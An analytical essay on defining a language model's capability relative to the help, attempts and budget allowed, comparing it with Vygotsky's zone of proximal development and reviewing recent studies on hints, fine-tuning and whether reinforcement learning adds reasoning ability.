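Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, point out that a model's default score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) depends not only on the model but also on the wording of the prompt, the rule for selecting tokens, and the way a program extracts and marks the answer. They describe a model whose score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 47 per cent to 25.14 after extra training. The model often wrote the correct answer, but a fault in the training had stopped it from learning where to end, so it carried on writing and appeared to have become worse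 at reasoning. When they repaired the fault without changing the training data, the score was 66.44, well above its score before the extra training.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. In the same paper, a model solved 0.05 per cent of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition with one attempt at each. With 128 attempts, it solved 6.67 per cent, or two of the 30.

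*Position* (2025) criticizes evaluations for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining "capability". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists a related open question: how to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but didn't get the right prompt.

### The definition

One answer is to make the help part of the claim. Model *M* can do task *T* relative to a set of interventions *I*, at success rate *p* and within budget *b*, if and only if there is an intervention *i* in *I* such that

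cost of using *i* with *M* on *T* ≤ *b*, and

probability that *M* succeeds at *T* with *i* ≥ *p*.

An intervention is anything the evaluator does to the model or its prompt, and asking the question with no further help counts as one. The cost includes any training and all the computation the model uses on its attempts. If *T* is a single problem, *p* applies to repeated attempts at it. If *T* is a kind of problem, *p* applies to new problems of that kind, and the same intervention has to be used for all of them.

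Adding interventions to *I* or money to *b* can only add abilities, and raising *p* can only remove them. It is also much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't, because one intervention that works is enough to show that it can, whereas showing that it can't requires every intervention in *I* to fail. If *I* contains all prompts of up to a thousand words, nobody can try them all. An evaluator who reports a failure has usually shown only that the prompts tried so far didn't work.

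### An example with 100 problems

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems by default, 65 with worked examples in the prompt, and 85 after fine-tuning on solutions to other problems. A problem counts as solved if the model gets it right in at least nine out of ten attempts. Suppose also that more help never stops the model from solving a problem it could solve with less.

| Interventions in *I* | Problems the model can do |
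|---|---|
| plain question | 40 |
| plain question, worked examples | 65 |
| plain question, worked examples, fine-tuning | 85 |

Under this definition, the model's ability depends on the help allowed, so no single number is its real ability. It can do 65 of the problems with prompts alone, and 85 if fine-tuning is allowed. If fine-tuning costs 500 dollars and the budget is ten, the last row drops back to 65. The model can't do the remaining 15 problems with any of these three interventions, though a better prompt might change that.

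The numbers change if examples sometimes do harm. Suppose they help the model solve 30 new problems but make it fail five of the original 40. The score with examples is still 65, but the second row should now be 70, because *I* also contains the plain question, and the model can solve those five problems when asked without examples.

An evaluator might instead treat the 100 problems as a sample and ask whether the model can do problems of this kind. At *p* = 0.6 it can do them with worked examples, but at *p* = 0.8 it can do them only after fine-tuning.

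Comparisons between models also depend on *I*. Another model that solves 50 problems by default and 55 with examples does better than the first model when neither gets help, but worse when both get examples. Ana and Ben's ranking similarly reversed when the examiner changed the order of the hints.

### How this differs from other definitions

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an account that the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin published in 2024. They argue that a model has a capability if there are background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

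Harding and Sharadin added the condition about trying because a model can give a right answer by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer without adding anything. They count an output as an attempt at addition only if addition explains it better than anything else does. To test this, an evaluator can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then replace "plus" with "the sum of", which should not. The model that always says 57 fails the first check. "Trying" is only a name for this pattern in a model's outputs, so the model doesn't need to have intentions.

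Harding and Sharadin aim to give one answer for each model, while the elicitation-relative definition gives a separate answer for each *I*. They identify a model by its weights and design, so they count a fine-tuned model as a new one. They would credit the model in the example with 65 problems and its fine-tuned successor with 85, though they accept that fine-tuning with few resources can be indirect evidence of what the original could do. The elicitation-relative definition avoids the question of whether a fine-tuned model is still the same model by explicitly including fine-tuning in the help. But it has no condition about trying, and the model that always outputs 57 shows why it may need one.

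Researchers who build or test models have offered narrower definitions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", which amounts to an *I* with one member. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) fixes a computing budget and sets two thresholds for success, one near zero and one high enough to count as reliable. The problems between them, which the model solves only sometimes, form the frontier of its learning.

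The closest formal match is a definition from Google DeepMind, in Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). A system knows how to reach a level of performance if it can do so within a stated budget of work, given at most a fixed amount of extra input. For systems whose outputs vary, Sunehag adds a required success rate. The limit on input serves part of the purpose of *I*. It covers hints but not fine-tuning, which changes the state of the system, and Sunehag counts the work of producing that new state separately.

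Sunehag also shows how success rate and budget trade off. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability θ, the number of attempts needed for an overall success rate of *p* is

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − θ), rounded up.

A model that solves a problem one time in five needs 11 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of solving it at least once. The extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer, and Sunehag counts the work of checking too. The competition score with 128 attempts did not include that work, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

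### Cui and Sachan's three groups

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, applied Vygotsky's term directly to models. For each model they sorted questions into those it answers correctly when asked directly, those it answers correctly only after worked examples, and those it gets wrong either way. They call the middle group the model's zone:

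{*x* : *F*(direct answer to *x*) < τ and *F*(answer to *x* after examples) > τ}

where *F* scores an answer and τ is the pass mark.

They tested eight of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on 1,319 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset and 6,703 texts from the EZStance dataset. The models had to classify each EZStance text as for, against or neutral towards a particular target.

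A program chose eight examples for each question. It gathered candidates, some similar to the question or its answer and some not, and then repeatedly added the one that most raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Cui and Sachan call these "oracle" examples, because choosing them requires knowing the answer. With these examples, a LLaMA model with 8 billion weights did about as well on arithmetic as the models with 70 billion.

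Cui and Sachan treat the measured zone as a lower bound, because a longer search might find better examples. But the method can also overestimate the zone. EZStance has only three possible answers, so the search might find eight examples that push the model towards "against" without improving its reading of the text. KATE, an existing method that chooses examples by their similarity to the question, is a better guide to what a user could achieve. On average, KATE's examples fell short of the oracle examples by about 20 per cent.

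The examples that KATE chose also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, a loss of up to 14 per cent of accuracy on arithmetic and up to 18 per cent on EZStance. For one of the largest models, this loss outweighed the gain from examples. Cui and Sachan still class the questions lost this way as directly solved, as the definition would if *I* included the plain question.

The models had rather different zones. Cui and Sachan measured the overlap between two models as the number of questions they share divided by the size of the smaller set. On arithmetic, the average overlap was 0.84 for directly solved questions but only 0.58 for zones. Part of that difference may come from the size of the sets, since large sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 80 questions out of 100 will share 64 on average, an overlap of 0.8.

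They used the results in two ways:

- They trained a statistical model to predict from a question's text whether a LLaMA model would answer it correctly, with and without examples. Its predictions were right 78 per cent of the time on arithmetic and 73 per cent on EZStance. They then supplied examples only where these seemed likely to help. On arithmetic, for six of the eight models, this could match or beat giving examples every time, with less text to process.
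- They fine-tuned one model starting with the questions on which they predicted the largest gain from examples. In most comparisons it learned faster and did better than when it met the questions in random order.

In a separate fine-tuning run, questions in the zone were harder to learn than those the model already solved directly, but easier than those it could solve neither directly nor with examples. This is a modest version of Vygotsky's forecast, since success with examples predicted which questions the model would learn more easily. The zone is just the difference between two sets *I*, one with the plain question and one that adds eight examples chosen with knowledge of the answer.

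### Graded hints

In 2026 several groups gave models help in steps, much as Brown's group had done with children. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked three models from 2025 to design simple machines that read a string of letters and accept or reject it according to a rule. When a model got a problem wrong, it received up to three hints. The first gave strings that its machine handled wrongly, the second said which stage of the reasoning had failed, and the third identified the exact error. For problems of medium difficulty, these are the running totals of initial failures put right:

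| | After hint 1 | After hint 2 | After hint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10% | 26% | 62% |
| Grok-4.1 | 39% | 67% | 80% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 49% | 62% | 74% |

Gemini leads after one hint and Grok after two, so the ranking depends on how much help *I* contains. The comparison is rough because each model got hints only on the problems it had failed, and Grok had failed far fewer. Most surprisingly, the last column shows that between a fifth and two fifths of these problems stayed unsolved even after an evaluator said exactly which step was missing, which reveals a good part of the answer. Shelat and colleagues think the models could repair local mistakes but not designs that were wrong as a whole.

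In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) took the opening steps of a solution written by a model trained to reason at length and gave them to a model that answers briefly. The "Minimum Effective Hint" is the fewest steps the brief model needs to get the answer right. Of about 1,000 problems, 36 per cent needed no hint, 26 per cent needed some of the steps, and 38 per cent were put in the full-solution group, which includes problems the model failed at every hint level.

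On 68 to 75 per cent of problems, the brief model succeeded with some number of steps but failed when given more. The extra steps may have distracted it, but the failures may also be due to luck, because the formula for the minimum hint sets no required success rate. A model with an 80 per cent chance of success at each of ten hint levels would succeed at all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. Repeating each attempt and setting a required success rate, *p*, would help to tell distraction from luck.

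A third study resembles the example with 100 problems. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, collected 151 mathematics problems in which two easier questions lead up to a hard one, and gave eight models the solution to one or both of the easier questions. The first solution raised accuracy on the hard question by 5.5 points on average, and the second, which lies closer to the goal, raised it by 8 points. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 16 per cent unaided and about 30 per cent with correct solutions to both. After training with such hints, it scored 41 per cent without them. These figures are approximate. Training used 105 of the problems, leaving only 46 for testing, and elsewhere the paper gives the same model's unaided score as about 21 per cent. *AutoScaffold* (2026), which cites Vygotsky, also trained models with temporary help and tested them without it, and reports a gain of 7.2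 points over ordinary training on one set of simulated tasks.

None of these studies puts different kinds of help on one scale, and neither did Vygotsky. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, offer a partial solution by measuring the value of a task description as the number of worked examples that would improve predictions equally. They found that language models underuse very specific descriptions when they answer immediately, but that most come close to the ideal when they can reason first. The value of a hint in practice therefore depends on whether the budget allows the model to reason before answering.

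### If any help is allowed

One objection is that without limits on *I* and *b*, every model would count as able to do everything. An evaluator could put the answer in the prompt and let the model copy it. Enough fine-tuning can also replace all the weights. A model with random weights would then count as able to do whatever any model of the same design can learn, and the definition would no longer distinguish between these models. Vygotsky answered the same objection about children by saying that help takes them only so far, but a model with the answer in its prompt may have no such limit.

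Researchers have suggested several restrictions, and each deals with part of the problem.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three levels of hints, none of which may reveal the final answer. A hint can follow this rule and still leave the model almost nothing to do. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) gives its models a growing share of the reference solution, and when the share reaches 100 per cent, they are prompted to verify the solution instead of completing it. By then the task is a different one, but the change is gradual and no particular percentage marks it.

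**A test for copying.** Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying works well for detecting copied answers. Suppose the prompt for the earlier train problem includes the answer, 160 kilometres. If the evaluator changes the journey from four hours to five but leaves the hint unchanged, a model that calculates the distance will output 200, while one that copies the hint will still output 160. This test detects copying from the prompt, but it doesn't limit how much fine-tuning a model can have, because a model that learned the method from a million solutions will also pass.

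*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a model as capable of a task if it can be "quickly tuned" to do it, relative to learning the task from scratch. A model that needs 1,000 solutions where an untrained one would need ten million qualifies. A model with random weights doesn't, because it has no head start. The definition gives odd results for easy tasks, though. A model that needs 1,000 examples where an untrained one needs 1,200 fails the test, even if the examples are easy to get. The paper calls its definition provisional.

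Sunehag's bound on input limits how much information a hint can contain. It works better for a long proof than for a sum, because the answer to a sum, such as "160", is shorter than almost any useful hint. For fine-tuning, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much predictive information the weights have absorbed from the training data, partly to tell whether training revealed an existing ability or created a new one.

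An evaluator can combine these limits, for example by banning answers, changing the numbers in each problem and capping the training budget. The objection shows that "this model can do *T*" is incomplete until someone states *I* and *b*, but it does not defeat the definition.

The choice of *I* can then depend on who will use the model. If customers can reach it only through a website, they can change the prompt but not the weights, so *I* should contain prompts. If the company publishes the weights, *I* should also include whatever fine-tuning a user could afford. The invented model could then do 65 of the 100 problems when used through a website and 85 when downloaded.

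## Which reading an account of model ability can borrow

The elicitation-relative definition requires evaluators to report what a model does with and without help, and they can do this without using Vygotsky's term. Researchers who borrow the term also commit themselves to claims about what help does to a learner and what the learner will do next. Some of those claims make little sense for a model whose weights don't change between conversations.

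### Four answers

The assessment reading suits someone testing a model before its release, who wants to know what the model can do as it stands. The help given in the test has to reveal the model's ability without changing it, because if the test taught the model the task, the result would describe a different model. A prompt does this better than an examiner's hint, because a hint leaves some trace in a child, while a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The zone also exists before the test, since the weights and the rule for selecting tokens already determine how likely the model is to succeed with each possible prompt.

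The first argument for the instructional reading is that a model's abilities come from training. A model with random weights can do nothing useful, and it stays that way without training. Vygotsky's strong claim, that a function never forms without teaching, is hard to defend for children but obviously true of models, if training counts as teaching. On this view, the zone is what a model could learn next from a given course of training, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing training problems. The word "development" also keeps its meaning, because training changes the model itself.

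An account of model ability could also use both readings, applying the assessment reading to help that leaves the weights unchanged and the instructional reading to training. In the earlier example, the model solved 40 problems alone, 65 with worked examples and 85 after fine-tuning. Under this division, the worked examples would have revealed an ability to solve 25 more problems, and fine-tuning would have taught the model to solve another 20. The division is easy to apply because anyone who has the weights can check whether they changed.

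An account of model ability could also borrow neither reading. By Chaiklin's standard, using the term "zone of proximal development" requires a theory of development. The report "The model solves 65 problems with these worked examples" is complete without such a theory, and calling the extra 25 problems a zone adds nothing to it.

### What carries over from the assessment reading

| Part of the assessment reading | For a model with fixed weights |
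|---|---|
| gap between solo and assisted performance | carries over |
| dependence of the gap on the help | carries over |
| success with help as a sign of understanding | needs a separate check |
| maturing functions | no counterpart |
| age norms | no counterpart |
| forecast of solo success tomorrow | no counterpart |

An evaluator can measure the gap between performance with help and performance alone more cleanly in a model than a psychologist can in a child, because starting a new conversation removes the help completely.

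Vygotsky inferred understanding from assisted success. Before drawing the same inference about a model, an evaluator has to test for copying, because a model can copy an answer from its prompt.

The closest equivalent to a maturing function in a model is a problem that it solves in, say, three attempts out of a hundred. Occasional success in a child might mean that an ability is developing, but a model's success rate will stay the same as long as its weights are fixed.

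Models have no ages, so nobody can measure their zones in years. The amount of training is a poor substitute, because two models trained on the same amount of text can differ in size and in what the text contained. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead grade each problem by how many attempts a particular model needs to solve it, from one to more than 256. This scale is useful for planning that model's training, but the same problem can be easy for one model and out of reach for another.

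The biggest loss in applying the zone to a model is the forecast that it will later do alone what it can now do with help. Under the same conditions, the model in the example will solve 40 problems alone today and 40 next year, however many worked examples people show it in the meantime. Software can save notes from one conversation and add them to the next prompt, but those notes are a form of help, and without them the score returns to 40. The only forecast left depends on training the model. The link that Cui and Sachan found between success with examples and easier fine-tuning is of this kind. It concerns what the model can be taught, so it belongs with the instructional reading.

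An account of model ability can therefore borrow the assessment reading's way of measuring, but not its forecast or its explanation of the result.

### Teaching the same learner twice

Valsiner objected that nobody can learn the same thing for the first time twice. This objection is much weaker for models, because a developer can copy a model's weights before training and then train each copy differently.

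Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, in effect tested two courses of practice on the same learner from the same starting point, which no psychologist could do with a child. They gave a small model arithmetic problems in which symbols stood for numbers, with a new random key for each problem. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers first used worked solutions to teach one version of the model to reason only backwards from the end. They then gave it reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers, on either short problems (two to five steps) or long ones (six to nine). Before the reinforcement learning, this version found the starting number in 38.9 per cent of long problems. That fell to 25.6 per cent after practice on short problems and rose to 96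 per cent after practice on long ones.

Researchers still cannot measure a zone that includes what a model could do with *any* help, but the obstacles are now time and money.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The proposed division treats all training as teaching. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the weights change so that correct attempts become more likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, so it is unclear whether the training teaches it to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it already produced occasionally.

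Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts before training. After training, it solves one of them in half of its attempts and never solves the other. Its average score with one attempt rises from 2 to 25 per cent, but its average score with 256 attempts falls from over 99 to 50 per cent. The model has become more reliable on a narrower range of problems.

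Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while the score with 256 attempts fell.

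A base model might do well with many attempts only through lucky guesses. To check this, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it had solved, those it got right less than 5 per cent of the time. It had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, does add new ones.

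The arithmetic of the training explains much of this result. A widely used method, GRPO, gives each attempt a score of

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the average and the standard deviation come from the group of attempts at the same problem. (In practice, the denominator includes a tiny extra number to avoid dividing by zero.) As Cai and colleagues point out, if every attempt fails, every score is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. With 16 attempts at a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries, there is a 15 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from. If the model solves it once in 10,000 tries, the chance is about one in 600. Plain reinforcement learning therefore has an outer limit, rather as Vygotsky thought teaching did.

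Several studies that found new abilities gave the model a way past this limit. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so that models could not have seen its programs before. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights failed all 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only perfect programs did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 training steps they switched back to rewarding only perfect programs. For some 450 more steps, fewer than 1 per cent of the model's programs were perfect. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family. It still struggled with problems from another set of tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

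Asking whether training created an ability makes sense only with a limit on attempts. Yue and colleagues themselves note that, with enough attempts, even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, so if any chance of success counted as having an ability, no training could create one. Within 128 attempts, this ability was new. An assessor could still say that it was there all along but too rare to detect, since no success in 12,800 attempts suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,000, not zero.

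Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the most convincing explanation of why the results conflict. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic stories with two to ten operations, so they knew what the models had already learned. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as right only if the steps were right too. On problems with up to ten operations, one-attempt scores rose but 128-attempt scores did not, as Yang Yue's group had found in the earlier study. But practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only sometimes, raised 128-attempt scores on longer problems by as much as 42 per cent.

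They found something similar when they changed the setting of the stories. Reinforcement learning didn't help the models use their arithmetic in a setting that made up 0.1 per cent or less of the original training text, but it worked well when the setting made up 1 per cent. These models had only 100 million weights and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the exact thresholds probably won't apply to larger ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives a similar explanation but calls the dispute unresolved.

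Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit deliberately. In each of three rounds, they found problems near the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts and trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them. They then used reinforcement learning on a wider set. Across five models, the average score with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved in total, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Since 350 problems remained unsolved, the trained models must also have failed on 38 that the base models could solve. The teacher's solutions probably account for some of the gain, which fits Yang Yue's finding about distillation.

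*Select and Improve* is less encouraging about new methods of reasoning, since none appeared in its experiments. A version of the model trained only to reason backwards solved about 12 per cent of long problems that suited forward reasoning, both before and after reinforcement learning. A version trained on both methods initially chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on long problems rose from 47 to 95.7 per cent.

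The evidence on combining skills is also mixed, though a little experience of combining them seems to matter a good deal. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped with problems in three to five parts only if the model had already seen worked solutions to two-part problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised one model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough.

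### The newest results

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined how much of the gain from reinforcement learning can be reproduced without changing the base model's weights.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for patterns of activity inside a small model that reinforcement learning had strengthened. Most concerned layout, such as starting a new step or marking the final answer. When the researchers added these patterns to the base model's activity, the share of answers both correct and properly marked rose from 5 to 19.2 per cent, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5 per cent). Accuracy changed much less when they scored answers without regard to format. The training had mostly taught the model to present its answers so that a program could find them.

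Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30 to 40.8 per cent. In a separate test, the researchers took 29 school arithmetic problems that another model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the solution, but whenever the two models chose different next tokens, which happened at about 4 per cent of tokens, they used the trained model's choice. The base model alone scored 10 per cent, the trained model 19.3 and the combination 18.4, so those few tokens recovered about nine tenths of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did,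 raised its score to 13.2 per cent.

The adjustment made by reinforcement learning is larger than these figures suggest, because 4 per cent of a 6,200-token solution is about 250 tokens, supplied exactly where the models disagreed. When the researchers kept to the base model's first choice at those places, with the same opening word, the score was only 14.7 per cent. The trained model's choices therefore contained something useful that the base model didn't reliably supply. Assisted assessment has long had the same difficulty when the help gives away much of the answer.

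### Where the division goes wrong

Each side of the dispute has found a real effect. Short training on familiar problems mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. Training at the limit of the model's ability, especially with partial credit or a few solutions from a teacher, can enable it to solve problems it had previously failed to solve in hundreds of attempts.

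The proposed division can't accommodate this, because it depends only on whether the weights changed. Du and colleagues' short training changed the weights but mostly brought out what the model could already do. A prompt that explains the rules of an invented programming language leaves the weights alone but gives the model information it could not have had. Whether the weights changed determines whether an effect lasts, but not whether the help revealed an ability or supplied one.

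An evaluator could give the original model 256 attempts at each of the 20 problems that the example model solves only after fine-tuning. If the original model solves 15 of them at least once, with valid working, the training mainly made those solutions more reliable. The other five solutions are new relative to that number of attempts. This comparison is more informative than calling all 20 "taught", and it doesn't require reading the zone as either assessment or instruction.

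### Training methods that cite Vygotsky

Developers who name a training method after the zone usually borrow the instructional reading, since they want help during training to lead the model to succeed later on its own. But they often use a test to choose the training problems, as an assessor would.

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the chip maker NVIDIA for training small "student" models with help from a large one. The student gets help on questions it answers correctly in fewer than half of its attempts. It sees the question with two solutions, one correct and one wrong, in random order and without labels. In another version, it sees a list of its own wrong answers and the reasoning behind them. In both versions, the student writes its own solution, which the training rewards if it is correct. A question can come back for practice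 until the student gets it right at least half the time without help, or until newer questions replace it.

The students get no help in the final tests. With the new method, the smallest student, with 0.8 billion weights, improved from 41 to 50.3 per cent on a set of image tests, compared with 45.5 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same system of repeated practice. The largest student, with 9 billion weights, gained only 2.8 points over its starting score. On tests of text and video, training the smallest student to match the large model's outputs lowered its average by 2.5 points, while the new method raised it by 6.8. This comparison recalls Vygotsky's distinction between imitation with understanding and mere copying.

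Lee and colleagues' method comes closer to Vygotsky's forecast than any evaluation of a model with fixed weights, because the student practises with help and later succeeds alone. But they don't measure a zone in his sense, because they include any question that the student usually fails and the large model can answer, without first checking that the student can solve it with help. Some of those questions may be far too hard, and the practice system deals with them only by eventually dropping them.

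*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the instructional reading. Its student model had learned from only 100 million words, an amount meant to be plausible for a child, and was poor at conversation. Asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied, "What's the matter?" A larger model rewrote the student's replies, and further training taught the student to prefer the rewritten versions. Its replies became more grammatical and coherent. The researchers then adjusted the teacher's language to the student's level. This step most resembles teaching within a zone, but it added little improvement.

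Cui and Sachan combine the two readings more clearly, since they measure a zone as an assessor would and then use the results to decide what to teach first. The earlier *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) is closer to Vygotsky's general theory. It proposes that artificial agents should learn to give themselves the kind of feedback they once received from people, so that a social exchange becomes a way of thinking.

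### Teaching models to think with symbols

In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Wallis (2026) makes the boldest use of the instructional reading. Wallis argues that a language model does what Vygotsky's circle called "primitive thinking", which means continuing familiar activities without using words to refer to things. A model that plays chess, for example, may be completing a sequence of moves that resembles good games, without tracking a knight as the same piece when it moves from one square to another.

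Wallis thinks toddlers begin in the same way. For example, a girl called Amara wakes up and says something like "duck". Her grandfather assumes that she wants to see the ducks and takes her to the pond. She first learns that the sound leads to ducks, and later that the word stands for them. She makes this progress because an adult keeps treating her sounds as if they meant something. Wallis concludes that thinking with symbols is a cultural skill that children acquire in such exchanges, and that models need to be taught it too.

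This is Vygotsky's strong claim applied to machines, but Wallis offers little evidence for it. The paper describes a simulated robot that navigates a maze by recalling what happened last time, which shows that completion can do more than one might expect, but it includes no experiment in which a language model learns to think with symbols. The chess example concerns GPT-3.5, a very old model by the standards of 2026.

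The arithmetic experiment in *Select and Improve* is a problem for Wallis. Each problem gave the symbols a new random meaning, so a model couldn't succeed by continuing a familiar sequence. The version trained on both methods of reasoning got over 95 per cent of long problems right. It had learned from about 2,000 worked solutions and an automatic reward, without a person guiding it. Wallis could reply that looking up a symbol's meaning is another practice the model has learned to complete. But Wallis would then need to say what a model must do to count as thinking with symbols, and Wallis's paper proposes no test for this.

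Wallis at least has a theory of development, which Chaiklin asks for. Studies of reinforcement learning, most of which never mention Vygotsky, have begun to produce findings that a better theory would have to explain. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models mastered calculations that split evenly into two parts before long, lopsided ones, and could also handle some arrangements that were absent from training. Du and colleagues found that layout changed first and reasoning improved more slowly.

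If researchers could use such regularities to predict which problems a model will solve alone after a stated course of training, they would have a good reason to call those problems the model's zone of proximal development. For now, a description such as "solved with eight worked examples" is more informative.
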